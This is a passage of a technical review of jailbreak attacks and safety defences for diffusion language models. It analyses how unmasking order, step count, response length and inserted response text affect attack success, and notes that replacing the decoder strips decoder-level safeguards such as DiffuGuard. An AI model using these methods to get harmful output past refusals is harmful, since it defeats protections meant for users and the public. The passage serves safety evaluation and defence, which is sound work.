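for every other token v. Suppose h were close to one for every partial response to a harmful request. The decoder would then almost always draw EOS, whichever position it chose, and order would hardly matter. So robustness to order depends on how well h holds up across all the partial responses that an order can produce.

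Random masks cover many of these but cannot cover them all. The paper's main text gives 30,000 training examples, while its appendix lists 3,021, of which 1,733 are harmful, used ten times each. On the appendix's figures, the network saw about 17,000 masked versions of harmful responses. A single 512-token response can be masked in 2⁵¹² ways. If the masking ratio is uniform, the chance that a random mask leaves exactly the first k of L tokens visible is

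$$\frac{1}{(L+1)\binom{L}{k}}$$

The chance that random masking in training leaves exactly the first ten of 512 tokens visible is about one in 10²³, yet every left-to-right response of that length passes through this state. The network may well generalise from responses with scattered gaps to ones where only the opening is visible, but the training procedure doesn't bound how badly it can behave on the worst partial response.

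### What A2D achieves under the default order

Jeung and colleagues tested the method with five attacks on 160 requests from HarmBench, using confidence-based unmasking. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary written refusals and, separately, with VRPO, a form of preference optimisation. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five attacks and three random seeds.

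| Added training | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 58.4% | 40.2% |
| Written refusals | 51.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |
| VRPO | 21.6% | 48.6% | 22.7% |
| A2D | 6.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |

Training on written refusals is the most useful comparison for A2D, because it also used random masks and harmful prompts from the same source. It hardly helped against DIJA, an attack in which parts of a harmful response are already in place. DIJA succeeded 79.6% of the time on LLaDA after refusal training and 1.3% after A2D. In refusal training, the only responses the model sees are partly masked refusals, so it gets no practice at stopping inside a harmful answer. A2D also kept attack success rates near zero in a harsher test that left only one sentence of a harmful response blank. On Dream, every other method failed that test more than 60% of the time.

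Most other abilities changed little. LLaDA's average score fell from 66.6% to 66.2% on general tests and from 41.4% to 40.6% on mathematics and science questions, and rose from 32.6% to 35.0% on programming. The A2D models refused none of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest. The evidence is weaker for longer harmless requests. On the 70 longest in another set, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, Dream's fell from 14.3% to 12.9%, and LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. These changes of six, one and six requests are too small to show whether A2D reduces compliance.

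Response length also mattered less after A2D. PAIR is an attack that revises its prompt in response to the model's replies. Against the original LLaDA-1.5, its success rate fell as responses got shorter. Refusal training disrupted that pattern, and at 256 tokens PAIR succeeded more often against the refusal-trained model than against the original. Against the A2D version, its success rate stayed low at every length tested. The main tests used 512 tokens because attacks succeeded often at that length.

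One use of A2D does not depend on the unmasking order, because the whole response is masked at the first step and the network makes the same predictions whatever order follows. An operator can read the EOS probability at the leftmost position and stop generation if it is high. With a threshold of 0.9, this made refusals of harmful requests about six times faster and wrongly stopped 1.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest. This probability can still change with the response length, and checking it protects people only if the operator acts on the result.

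### Five orders under attack

Jeung and colleagues then repeated three of the attacks under five unmasking orders. Each cell below gives the success rate of PAIR, then that of ReNeLLM, which disguises the request.

| Order | LLaDA | LLaDA with A2D | LLaDA-1.5 | LLaDA-1.5 with A2D | Dream | Dream with A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 71.3 / 51.9 | 22.5 / 18.8 | 72.5 / 54.4 | 18.8 / 20.6 | 19.4 / 49.4 | 4.4 / 7.5 |
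| Right to left | 76.9 / 54.4 | 8.8 / 7.5 | 74.4 / 50.0 | 8.1 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Confidence | 76.3 / 56.3 | 12.5 / 17.5 | 70.0 / 57.6 | 11.3 / 21.3 | 11.3 / 40.6 | 4.4 / 9.4 |
| Entropy | 75.0 / 53.1 | 9.4 / 12.5 | 75.6 / 56.3 | 13.1 / 9.4 | 18.8 / 50.0 | 3.8 / 6.9 |
| Random | 73.1 / 58.1 | 18.1 / 10.6 | 75.0 / 51.9 | 15.6 / 8.1 | 11.3 / 11.9 | 1.9 / 1.3 |

In every unmasking order tested, DIJA succeeded 77% to 88% of the time on the original models and at most 4% of the time after A2D.

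For the original LLaDA, order made no detectable difference. Its PAIR results range from 71.3% to 76.9% (114 to 123 of 160 requests), and two independent samples of that size with the same true rate would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. ReNeLLM's rates on LLaDA are just as flat, at 52% to 58%, though they had plenty of room to rise or fall. PAIR's high rates, which leave little room for an order to make things worse, therefore can't be the whole explanation. But with 160 requests, a difference of less than about 11 points would usually go undetected. And if the experimenters ran PAIR afresh for each order, the attack could have adapted to an order that favoured refusals.

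After A2D, PAIR's success rate differed between unmasking orders by more than chance is likely to explain. On LLaDA, PAIR succeeded on 36 of 160 requests (22.5%) under left-to-right order and on 14 under right-to-left order. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear less than once in a thousand such comparisons, which is still convincing after allowing for the ten possible pairs of orders. LLaDA-1.5 shows the same pattern, with 30 successes under left-to-right order and 13 under right-to-left order. PAIR's success rate on LLaDA is 12.5% under the default confidence-based order, so an evaluator who ran only that order would miss the 22.5% rate on the same weights. A2D still lowers the worst LLaDA result in the whole comparison from 84.4% to 22.5%.

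It isn't clear why left-to-right order is A2D's weakest against PAIR. The rarity of solid openings among random masks might contribute, but right-to-left order needs equally rare patterns and has the lowest attack success rate. It may also matter that PAIR prompts often specify an opening, which a left-to-right decoder writes first. In one published example, the A2D model wrote the requested opening and then stopped. The pattern doesn't hold for every attack, since A2D's worst result against ReNeLLM on LLaDA-1.5 came under the default order.

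Dream's near-zero failure rates against PAIR and ReNeLLM under right-to-left order, the lowest in the table, are an artefact of empty responses. Jeung and colleagues note that the model mostly produced end-of-sequence tokens, and they suspect this is because it was derived from Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model. With the same weights and the same order, Dream failed 85.0% of the time against DIJA.

A2D refuses by outputting end-of-sequence tokens, which a model can also output when the unmasking order breaks its generation. Part of A2D's success under right-to-left order could therefore be breakdowns counted as refusals. Sending harmless requests under the same order would show whether the model still answers, but the over-refusal tests used only confidence-based unmasking.

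Random order raises a similar doubt. ReNeLLM's success rate on the original Dream fell from 49.4% under left-to-right order to 11.9% under random order, far more than chance would explain. But random order can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks, so the model may be failing to write a usable harmful answer. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) found that fully random order cut LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 78.6% to 43.3%, while left-to-right order scored 78.0%. The damage depends on the settings, since Nie and colleagues measured 72.0% on the same test with random selection.

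The five orders are also less varied than they look. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) compared programs that diffusion models wrote under different orders. Programs written under confidence-based and entropy-based rules were similar in structure to those written left to right. Programs written in random order were much less similar to the left-to-right ones, even when both were correct. Testing left-to-right, confidence and entropy orders may therefore be nearly the same as repeating one test three times, and the other two orders, which differ most from these, are the most likely to produce broken text.

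A2D does not automatically protect against other schedule changes. In *Re-Mask and Redirect*, Singh tested it against an attack that revises committed tokens, and the A2D model failed more often (89.9%) than the undefended one (76.1%).

### Plain requests under six orders

The five-order comparison used only attack prompts and left out even the mildest of the five attacks, which uses fixed prompts and succeeded 14.6% of the time on LLaDA under the default order. The comparison therefore can't show whether ordinary refusals survive reordering, which is what matters to most operators.

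Mo and colleagues tested LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, LLaDA-MoE and Dream on 150 unmodified harmful requests. Each model generated 256 tokens in 256 steps at temperature zero, in blocks of 64. They added a sixth order, which fills the position where the margin between the top candidates is largest. GPT-4o judged the responses. Dream gave no harmful responses under any order, and LLaDA-MoE gave at most one. The highest count under any order was five out of 150, for LLaDA-1.5. The true rate in that case could be as high as about 8%, so the test rules out a collapse of refusals but not a modest weakening.

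Random and right-to-left orders did no worse than the others, although the timing of refusal words suggested they would. LLaDA gave no harmful responses under right-to-left order. Decoding in blocks may be one reason. If the decoder finished the blocks from left to right, as is usual, it would reach the opening words within 64 steps even when it filled each block from right to left. A plainly harmful request may also make a refusal likely at every position, so the first tokens unmasked belong to a refusal wherever they fall. Block length made little difference. With blocks of 16 to 128 tokens, LLaDA's harmful-response rate on plain requests stayed at or below 5% in every order.

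These block-length tests also give a rough measure of noise. A left-to-right decoder that fills one token at a time follows the same order at every block length, so its results at temperature zero should not change with block length. In tests with text inserted around the response, they differed by up to four percentage points on the same requests. A gap of that size between two unmasking orders is therefore not evidence that the order had an effect.

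The gaps were larger when Mo and colleagues gave LLaDA 1,024 tokens to fill. It gave harmful responses to 33 of the 150 plain requests under the confidence-based order but only seven under left-to-right order. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but broken text probably explains it. In their example of a left-to-right response at that length, the model repeated one meaningless phrase. Attacks that had succeeded about two thirds of the time at 256 tokens also mostly failed under left-to-right order at 1,024 tokens.

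The number of steps may be the cause. If the default of 256 steps was used, the decoder had to fill four tokens at once. A left-to-right decoder would then choose four neighbouring tokens independently of one another, while other orders could spread the four tokens out. At 512 tokens the two orders gave similar results. Left-to-right decoding produced harmful responses to 17 requests, and confidence-based decoding to 13.

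Among plain requests, unmasking order had its clearest effect in a privacy test, where leak rates were far from both zero and 100%. The model played a database manager whose instructions contained people's contact details, and a third party asked for them. Mo and colleagues sent 500 of these requests to each of the four models and counted a leak whenever the exact information appeared in the response.

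| Order | Average leak rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 53.8% |
| Left to right | 51.2% |
| Margin | 46.4% |
| Confidence | 42.0% |
| Entropy | 42.0% |
| Right to left | 23.0% |

Each figure is based on 2,000 responses, so the gap of nearly 12 points between random and confidence-based order is well beyond sampling error. Garbled text can't explain the gap either, because a garbled response is less likely to contain an exact telephone number. Garbling probably does explain the low right-to-left figure, as Mo and colleagues note. They suggest that the words of a privacy-protecting reply tend to gain high confidence early, so confidence-based rules commit them first and the ordinary loop then keeps them. This would make confidence-based order, the common default, safer than random order for such requests, although Li and colleagues report a harmful bias in the same kind of rule under jailbreak attacks.

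### When part of the response is already in place

Unmasking order had its largest effects when the experimenters put text around the blank response before generation started. With text on both sides, LLaDA failed 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the order and the text, so its results have little room to vary. Dream's results are more informative, and the table combines them for the 150 requests with short inserted texts.

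| Order | Text after the response | Text before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13% | 34% |
| Left to right | 29% | 97% |
| Right to left | 35% | 52% |
| Entropy | 19% | 78% |
| Confidence | 15% | 62% |
| Margin | 12% | 67% |

The weights and requests stayed the same within each column. Left-to-right order was the most harmful by a wide margin when text was inserted on both sides of the response, but right-to-left order was the most harmful when text was inserted only after it. Mo and colleagues explain the right-to-left result by noting that this order begins next to the inserted text and is most directly influenced by it. The same reasoning would explain why left-to-right order does worst when the inserted text also includes an opening that agrees to the request. An order that looks relatively safe with one kind of inserted text can therefore be much less safe with another.

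Inserting text doesn't always require access to the weights, because some hosted services let users supply the text around a gap. Mo and colleagues tested one such commercial model, Mercury Edit 2, under its provider's decoding schedule. The model gave no harmful responses to plain requests, but with longer text on both sides of the gap, it responded harmfully to 70% of the requests in one set and 74% in the other.

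## Do fewer steps, longer responses or revisable tokens change safety?

All three can change safety, but the evidence doesn't support a simple rule such as "more steps are safer". In tests with different numbers of steps, an attack on LLaDA succeeded least often with the fewest steps, perhaps because the text was becoming incoherent. Very long responses make LLaDA more likely to answer plain harmful requests. Revising committed tokens could help or hurt, but most published tests can't show which because their decoders never change a committed token.

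### The argument that denoising protects

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, argue that the denoising process itself suppresses harmful responses. They attacked LLaDA-1.5 with GCG and saw words of agreement such as "Sure" appear in early steps and then give way to a refusal. To explain this, they define a safety distance D, the probability that the text at a given step is not safe. They number the steps backwards, so that step 0 is the finished response, and assume that each step shrinks the distance by some factor α below 1:

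$$D_{t-1}\le\alpha_t D_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_0\le\delta\prod_{t=1}^{t^*}\alpha_t$$

t* is the number of steps left when the attack takes effect, and δ is the largest distance the attack can cause at that point. If every step multiplied the risk by 0.9, 32 steps would leave 3% of the initial risk and 8 steps would leave 43%.

This doesn't show that fast decoding is unsafe, because the factor of 0.9 is an assumption and need not stay the same when the number of steps changes. A decoder that writes 128 tokens commits 16 per step if it takes 8 steps and four per step if it takes 32. If each larger step had the same effect as four smaller ones, its factor would be 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and eight steps would also leave 3%.

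The real factor also seems to be much closer to 1. He et al. estimate the distance at each step as the share of sampled responses that contain no phrase from a list of common refusal wording, and they score finished responses with the same list. After PAIR attacks, 63% of LLaDA-1.5's finished responses to 100 harmful requests contained no such phrase. The distance can't start above 1, so the factors for the 32 steps must multiply to at least 0.63, an average of at least 0.986 per step. At 0.986, 32 steps would leave 64% of the initial risk and 8 steps would leave 89%.

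On LLaDA-1.5, the distance stayed high throughout generation under the ReNeLLM attack. He and colleagues attribute this to a feature that ReNeLLM shares with a wider class of attacks, which they call context nesting. Their own context-nesting attack succeeded on 87% of requests, compared with 16% for PAIR. As further evidence, they multiply the estimated factors for each attack and find that the product is close to 1 for context nesting. But this product only confirms that the attack worked and doesn't explain why. Each estimated factor is the ratio of one distance to the one before it, so the product is the last distance divided by the first. ReNeLLM left 97% of responses without a refusal phrase, so its product had to be at least 0.97.

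A falling distance is also a poor predictor of whether the final response will be harmful. On the original LLaDA, the distance fell even under the ReNeLLM attack, which still succeeded on 63% of requests. If 16% of runs end in a harmful response, the average chance of a harmful ending across the partial responses at any earlier step is also 16%. The distance can fall while this average stays the same because the distance measures how the intermediate text looks.

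GCG's low success rate is not strong evidence of protection either. The attack succeeded on 16% of requests to LLaDA-1.5, which He and colleagues contrast with the roughly 50% another study found on Llama-3-8B, a left-to-right model. But when Yamabe and Sakuma adapted GCG to diffusion models, it succeeded on 49.5% of requests to LLaDA-1.5 on the same benchmark. The two studies of LLaDA-1.5 used different decoders, since He and colleagues forced the model to write from left to right, but much of the apparent protection may have come from using an attack designed for another kind of model.

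### Tests that changed the number of steps

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models*, varied the number of steps directly. They used an attack that places text in the response before generation starts, and kept that text the same throughout. The table gives attack success rates for 256-token responses.

| Steps | Tokens per step | LLaDA base | LLaDA | MMaDA base | MMaDA fine-tuned |
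|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 50.5% | 58.5% | 64% | 80% |
| 64 | 4 | 62% | 82% | 62% | 90% |
| 128 | 2 | 66% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 256 | 1 | 54% | 76% | 60% | 84% |

On the instruction-tuned LLaDA, 32 steps was the safest setting by 17.5 points, and going from 64 to 256 steps made little difference. If extra steps mainly cleaned up harmful text, 32 steps should have been the most dangerous setting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the inserted text has less influence when the decoder fills eight positions at once. They also warn that so much parallel decoding lowers the quality of the text, which makes it unsuitable as a defence. Without harmless requests run at the same settings, we can't tell how much of that 17.5-point difference came from broken responses. The MMaDA base model went from 62% to 90% and back to 60%, which is another reason not to read a smooth trend into these figures.

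He and colleagues also varied the number of tokens decoded per step, apparently between two and eight, but only for context nesting. Attack success rates stayed high at every setting. Since LLaDA-1.5 had no protection against this class of attack by their own measure, the test couldn't show whether fewer steps weaken protection that does exist. Repeating it with PAIR would have been more informative.

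Neither study varied the number of steps for plain requests, but the two used different numbers on the same benchmark of 100 unmodified harmful requests. LLaDA gave harmful responses to 15% of them in the tests of He and colleagues, which used 32 steps, and to 2% in those of Yamabe and Sakuma, which used 128. Both generated 128 tokens and used GPT-4o as the judge. Fewer steps might explain the gap, but so might differences in the judging instructions or the unmasking order. Running the same weights on these requests with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps would take little compute and would show whether the number of steps matters.

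Decoders that use a confidence threshold have no fixed number of steps to vary. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (2026) tests thresholds from 0.70 to 0.95 and reports the average number of steps alongside accuracy. Safety tests also need to report the average number of steps, because a stock refusal is highly predictable and could finish in a few steps, while a less predictable answer to a harmful request might take many more under the same threshold.

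### Longer responses

Yamabe and Sakuma tested response lengths from 32 to 512 tokens and found that, with no attack, the share of harmful responses rose at 512. They suggest that, because refusals are usually short, a long row of masks steers the model toward a long answer instead. Mo and colleagues similarly found that, under confidence-based unmasking, LLaDA answered far more plain harmful requests with 1,024 tokens to fill than with 256. Jeung and colleagues found that the PAIR attack succeeded less often against LLaDA-1.5 when responses were shorter.

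Length can have the opposite effect when an attack depends on text already in the response. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, such an attack succeeded on LLaDA 58% of the time at 128 tokens, 80% at 256 and 512, and 54% at 1,024. The inserted text stayed near the start, so most masked positions in the longest responses were far from it. When they spread the text across the whole response, length had little effect on the attack's success rate against the instruction-tuned models.

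Length is also easy to confuse with speed. When the number of steps is fixed, a longer response means more tokens per step, which may have affected Mo and colleagues' results at 1,024 tokens. Separating the two effects takes two comparisons, one with the number of steps fixed and one with tokens per step fixed.

### The argument that early tokens decide the outcome

Yamabe and Sakuma measured how much early harmful tokens affect the rest of a response. They placed tokens from a harmful response at a chosen step, then let LLaDA finish normally. They used 128 steps for 128 tokens, so choosing a later step meant placing more harmful tokens. The first column of results below shows how often the original model's response was harmful, and the other two show the effects of additional training.

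| Harmful tokens in place, on average | Original LLaDA | Trained from blank responses | Trained to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| 4 | 44% | 22% | 1% |
| 8 | 69% | 49% | 3% |
| 16 | 89% | 77% | 8% |
| 32 | 97% | 92% | 51% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that later steps correct harmful text. After a single harmful token, 127 steps remained, so multiplying the risk by 0.9 at each step would have reduced it to almost zero. The measured rate of 17% implies an average factor of at least 0.986. With 16 harmful tokens and 112 steps remaining, the implied factor is at least 0.999. These calculations treat the judge's verdict as the safety distance, but no reasonable change of judge would bring the factor near 0.9.

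Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, looked for the same persistence inside the network. They gave LLaDA jailbreak prompts and scored each position in the first block of the response by how closely the network's activations matched a pattern typical of harmful text. The scores rose during denoising. In successful jailbreaks, 80% of the positions that were above a risk threshold when the decoder committed them were still above it 32 steps later, compared with 64% in failed ones.

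The figure for failed jailbreaks is more informative because those responses ended safely even though most of the risky positions stayed risky. Denoising can therefore end in a refusal without removing the signs of harm, so the activation score isn't a direct measure of harm. A refusal often names the thing it refuses to help with, and Yamabe and Sakuma found that inserting words such as "weapon" didn't consistently make LLaDA less likely to refuse.

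### Training a model to recover

Yamabe and Sakuma attribute the problem to safety training that always starts from a blank response. Their remedy, recovery alignment, starts training from partly harmful responses:

1. Take a harmful request and a harmful response to it, and mask most of the response.
2. Let the model fill in the masked positions.
3. Score the result for safety and usefulness with a separate reward model.
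4. Adjust the weights to make high-scoring completions more likely.

The number of harmful tokens left in place grows over the course of training. If it grows too large, training becomes unstable, and the model learns to write meaningless responses that the reward model scores highly.

Both trained versions in the table used the same reward method, but only one started from partly harmful responses, so comparing them isolates the benefit of this starting point. With 16 harmful tokens in place, that version failed 8% of the time and the other failed 77%. The training also helped against attacks that work through the prompt alone. PAIR's success rate on LLaDA fell from 44% to 10% and Crescendo's from 81% to 45%, although ReNeLLM's fell only from 93% to 72%. Average accuracy on eleven general tests barely changed (52.2% before and 52.6% after), but one programming score fell from 22.0% to 17.1%.

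Recovery is limited when committed tokens are permanent, because the model can't delete the harmful tokens and has to write a refusal around them. With 32 of 128 positions already filled, it failed half the time. On MMaDA, which started with little safety training, the recovery-trained version failed 34% of the time with 16 harmful tokens and 79% with 32.

The training used a single schedule of 128 tokens, 128 steps, random unmasking order and a temperature of 0.7. When Yamabe and Sakuma varied the response length afterwards, the same number of harmful tokens did more damage in shorter responses, where they filled a larger share of the text. Random order exposes the model to harmful tokens in many positions, which should help under other orders, but confidence-based unmasking leaves different patterns of masked positions. A faster schedule could also commit many harmful tokens in one step,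 before the model can recover.

### Committing a refusal before it fades

In Dream, as in LLaDA, refusals can fade before the decoder commits them. A refusal word was the top prediction at some step in 96% of Dream's unsafe responses, but the decoder committed a refusal word in only 2% of them. The refusal signal lasted an average of five steps in unsafe responses and 19 in safe ones.

*Beyond Token Positions* therefore proposes a decoding rule called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, which needs no training. It watches the first eight positions during the first eight steps. At each one it adds up the probability of refusal words, $m_{\text{ref}}$, and of words that suggest agreement, $m_{\text{agree}}$. It commits the likeliest refusal word if the following holds for three steps in a row and a refusal word is among the ten most probable tokens:

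$$m_{\text{ref}}\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad m_{\text{ref}}\ge m_{\text{agree}}+0.001$$

The threshold τ is 0.0059 for LLaDA and 0.0022 for Dream, so the rule can commit a refusal word whose probability is below 1%. It does this at most twice per response. The threshold comes from the probabilities of refusal words in responses to harmless programming requests, which makes false alarms less likely.

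| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with rule | Dream | Dream with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 28.8% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.5% | 34.0% | 26.5% | 12.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 54.7% | 54.4% | 29.3% | 29.1% |

The first two rows give attack success rates. The weights were the same with and without the rule, so these results are direct evidence that the commitment rule alone can change safety. But the gains on LLaDA are modest, and LLaDA's failure rate on one set of plain requests rose from 1.3% to 1.6%. Two human evaluators checked 100 responses to DIJA attacks on LLaDA and found 14 and 12 harmful without the rule, and 7 and 8 with it.

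The attacks in these tests seem to have been unusually weak. DIJA succeeded on LLaDA only 8% of the time on JailbreakBench, compared with 92% in Yamabe and Sakuma's tests and 86% in Lee and colleagues' tests. ReNeLLM's success rate started at 0.33%, so its fall to zero is almost no evidence that the rule works. The rule might be less effective against full-strength attacks.

The rule would also work differently at other speeds, because it counts steps instead of tokens. It can first act at the third step. By then, a decoder that commits one token per step has placed only two tokens, while one that writes 128 tokens in eight steps has placed 32. Those 32 tokens may be harmless, but if they are harmful, the refusal comes too late, since LLaDA failed 97% of the time with that many harmful tokens.

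### Do the two arguments conflict?

The findings of He et al. and of Yamabe and Sakuma conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different tokens. Both groups used decoders that cannot change a token once it is committed. Until then, a prediction of "Sure" at an early step can become "Sorry" later. He et al. observed changes of this kind, while Yamabe and Sakuma studied tokens that the decoder had already committed.

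Taken literally, however, the assumption behind the stepwise bound doesn't fit permanent tokens. Suppose the committed text already contains instructions so harmful that no ending could make the response safe. The safety distance is then 1 at that step and every later one, so the factor is 1, but the assumption requires it to be less than 1. Only a decoder that can erase what it has written could meet the assumption in every case. The bound therefore better describes a decoder that revises its text, or the steps before any such instructions are committed.

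On this view, cutting the number of steps mainly gives predictions less time to change before the decoder commits them. That would preserve an early refusal that might otherwise disappear, but also an early "Sure" that might otherwise become "Sorry". The effect on safety would depend on which is more common for a given kind of request. No published experiment has tested this directly, but it would explain why a single rule about the number of steps fits the evidence so poorly.

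### When committed tokens can change

Permanent tokens also offer some protection, because a committed refusal stays in place. Singh found that refusals in three safety-tuned models can fail when committed tokens can be masked again, although masking them again succeeded only 4.4% of the time on its own.

Revision can also improve safety. Lee and colleagues built a defence that checks the first block of a response with a small classifier. If the block looks unsafe, the decoder masks it again, along with part of the prompt, and rewrites it while the defence steers the network's activations towards refusal. On one benchmark, the average success rate of three attacks fell from 41% to 23% on LLaDA, but only from 18.5% to 17.3% on Dream. The defence combines revision with steering, so these averages don't show how much revision contributed.

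A simple invented model shows why the same revision rule could help in one test and hurt in another. Suppose each round of revision turns a refusal into a harmful response with probability a, and a harmful response into a refusal with probability b. If a share h₀ of responses is harmful at the start, the share after n rounds is

$$h_n=\frac{a}{a+b}+\left(h_0-\frac{a}{a+b}\right)(1-a-b)^n$$

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.05, 32 rounds would raise a harmful share from 2% to 15% but lower one from 80% to 25%. Revision would therefore appear to make the model safer in a test that used only strong attacks, and less safe in a test that used only plain requests. In a real model, a and b would vary with the request and change from round to round.

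A test with permanent tokens measures only the starting share, h₀, not a or b. A model that revises its text therefore needs its own safety test, run with the revision rule and number of rounds that the operator will use.

Such a test should record how often refusals become harmful responses and how often the reverse happens, as well as the final attack success rate. It should also judge the text only after the last revision, because the decoder can rewrite a response that passed a safety check partway through generation.

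## Do safeguards built into the decoder survive when the decoder is replaced?

Safeguards built into the decoder do not survive when it is replaced. They change only how the model's predictions become text and leave the weights alone, so anyone who runs the same weights with an ordinary decoder gets the unprotected model. Attack success then returns to the rates without the safeguard, which papers on these safeguards already report, so measuring the loss takes no new experiment. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can keep the safeguard on, but retests suggest that some of the measured protection comes from the model producing broken text instead of refusing.

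The rule that commits refusal words early belongs to this class, as does DiffuGuard (Li et al., ICLR 2026).

### Early words and random noise

DiffuGuard grew out of experiments on LLaDA's first few steps. Li and colleagues looked inside the network as it processed five jailbreak prompts and found that refusal words, such as "sorry", and words of agreement, such as "Here", had high probabilities at the same time in different positions. They argue that confidence-based unmasking handles this conflict badly because it discards a refusal word whenever a harmful continuation has slightly higher confidence.

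They then fixed the first words of the response. Starting with "Sure" raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests by 76.9 points, and starting with "Sorry" lowered it on jailbreak prompts by 24.3 points. That drop exceeds the 23.95% baseline in their main results, so this experiment must have started from a different rate. In another test with 64 steps, they placed "Sorry" in the first position at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Earlier placement lowered the success rate more, and the difference between early and midway placement was about 22.6 points. At two tokens per step, the decoder has already committed 62 tokens before step 32.

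DiffuGuard's first component therefore adds random noise to the choice of positions, mostly in the early steps. At step n of N, each masked position i gets the score

$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i+\alpha_n R_i,\qquad \alpha_n=\alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

where c is the model's confidence in its prediction and R is a random number between 0 and 1. The decoder keeps the predictions with the highest scores. The starting noise level, α₀, was 0.7 for Dream and 0.3 for the other models.

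Suppose "Here" has a confidence of 0.9, "sorry" has 0.6 at another position, and the decoder can keep only one of them. The confidence rule always keeps "Here". With a noise weight α of 0.3, the decoder keeps "sorry" 4.5% of the time, and with α at 0.9, 47% of the time. If α starts at 0.3 and decays over 64 steps, the noise is too weak to reverse this choice after step 15. The noise never changes what the network predicts at a given step, so it can help only when a safe word is already a leading prediction at some position.

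### What changing the unmasking rule achieved

Li and colleagues also compared unmasking rules without the rest of DiffuGuard. In the table, PAD is an attack that, like DIJA, puts text into the response before generation starts. All figures except those in the last column are attack success rates.

| Model and rule | WildJailbreak | AutoDAN | PAD | DIJA | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
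| LLaDA, confidence | 23.95% | 39.23% | 93.65% | 98.65% | 74.68% |
| LLaDA, constant noise (α = 0.3) | 21.00% | 34.42% | 89.81% | 97.12% | 67.55% |
| LLaDA, random | 20.65% | 29.62% | 88.65% | 95.96% | 63.91% |
| Dream, confidence | 3.30% | 0% | 99.23% | 99.23% | 77.48% |
| Dream, random | 2.30% | 0% | 96.35% | 79.23% | 70.58% |

Random order lowered the success rate of every attack whose rate had room to fall, but it also made both models worse at mathematics. The judge is instructed to count filler and irrelevant text as safe, so a general loss of ability could explain the apparent gain in safety. The WildJailbreak result on LLaDA fits this explanation, since the attack's success rate and the model's mathematics accuracy both fell by about 14% of their original values. The explanation is less convincing for AutoDAN, whose success rate fell by a quarter, or for DIJA on Dream, whose success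 rate fell by a fifth while accuracy fell by 9%.

Jeung and colleagues' test of five orders could not have reliably detected an effect as small as three points on WildJailbreak. The confidence rule's harmful bias also seems to depend on the kind of request, since random order did worse than the confidence rule in Mo and colleagues' privacy test.

In their introduction, Li and colleagues report that randomness has an effect of about 10.3 points on WildJailbreak, three times the 3.3 points in the table, but they don't state which settings produced the larger figure. The closest match is in their tests of decaying noise, where starting levels of 0.6 and 0.9 lowered LLaDA's rate by 9.4 and 10.6 points, to 14.55% and 13.35%. If the larger figure comes from those tests, 3.3 points is the effect of replacing the confidence rule with a random one, and about 10 points is the effect of mixing the two,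 with randomness that starts strong and then decays.

Surprisingly, the mixture works much better than full randomness. Random choices might help in the early steps but do harm later, for example by disrupting a refusal that has already begun. However, constant and decaying noise both gave 21.00% at a level of 0.3, which is some evidence against this explanation.

### Auditing and rewriting the first block

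Noise did almost nothing against PAD and DIJA on LLaDA, so DiffuGuard has a second component:

1. Run the network on the plain harmful request and average its activations.
2. Average the activations again at the first step of generation from the full prompt, including any attack text.
3. Compute the cosine distance between the two averages.
4. If the distance is at least 0.1, mask 90% of the first block again once the decoder has finished it.
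5. Refill the block over eight extra steps, banning from each position the token it held before.

The distance depends only on the first step, so the audit detects a suspicious prompt but doesn't check what the block contains. The audit also needs the plain request separately from the attack text, which is easy in a benchmark but harder for a provider that receives both as one message.

The tests on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA used 128-token responses and 128-token blocks, so the "first block" was the whole response. A repair then has to write about 115 tokens in eight steps, or roughly 14 per step, compared with two per step in the original generation. Decoding that many tokens in parallel, with the original choices banned, is likely to damage the text.

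The main results are averages over six tests: WildJailbreak, JailbreakBench, PAD, DIJA, AutoDAN and GCG. Li and colleagues also tried a "self-reminder", a safety instruction in the system prompt.

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | DiffuGuard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47.1% | 30.4% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 46.7% | 28.2% | 32.0% | 13.4% |
| Dream | 34.9% | 34.0% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
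| MMaDA | 62.7% | 39.7% | 40.4% | 18.3% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 47.9% to 14.7%, comes from using DiffuGuard and the self-reminder together. DiffuGuard alone lowered the rate to 27.8%, and the self-reminder alone lowered it to about 33%. The self-reminder is an instruction, so it can stay in place when someone replaces the decoder.

The test of DiffuGuard's separate parts has a similar mix-up. It lists LLaDA's rate under AutoDAN as 16.73% with the full method, but the main results list that figure for DiffuGuard with the self-reminder. DiffuGuard alone had a rate of 31.54%, slightly worse than the plain random rule.

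Most of the protection against PAD and DIJA came from the audit and repair. Adding it cut DIJA's success rate on LLaDA from 98.1% to 51.9%. The protection depends heavily on how much of the block the decoder masks again. When it masked 75% instead of 90%, PAD's success rate on LLaDA was 88%, not far below the 94% with no defence. An operator could therefore lose most of DiffuGuard's protection against PAD by changing this setting, even with DiffuGuard still running.

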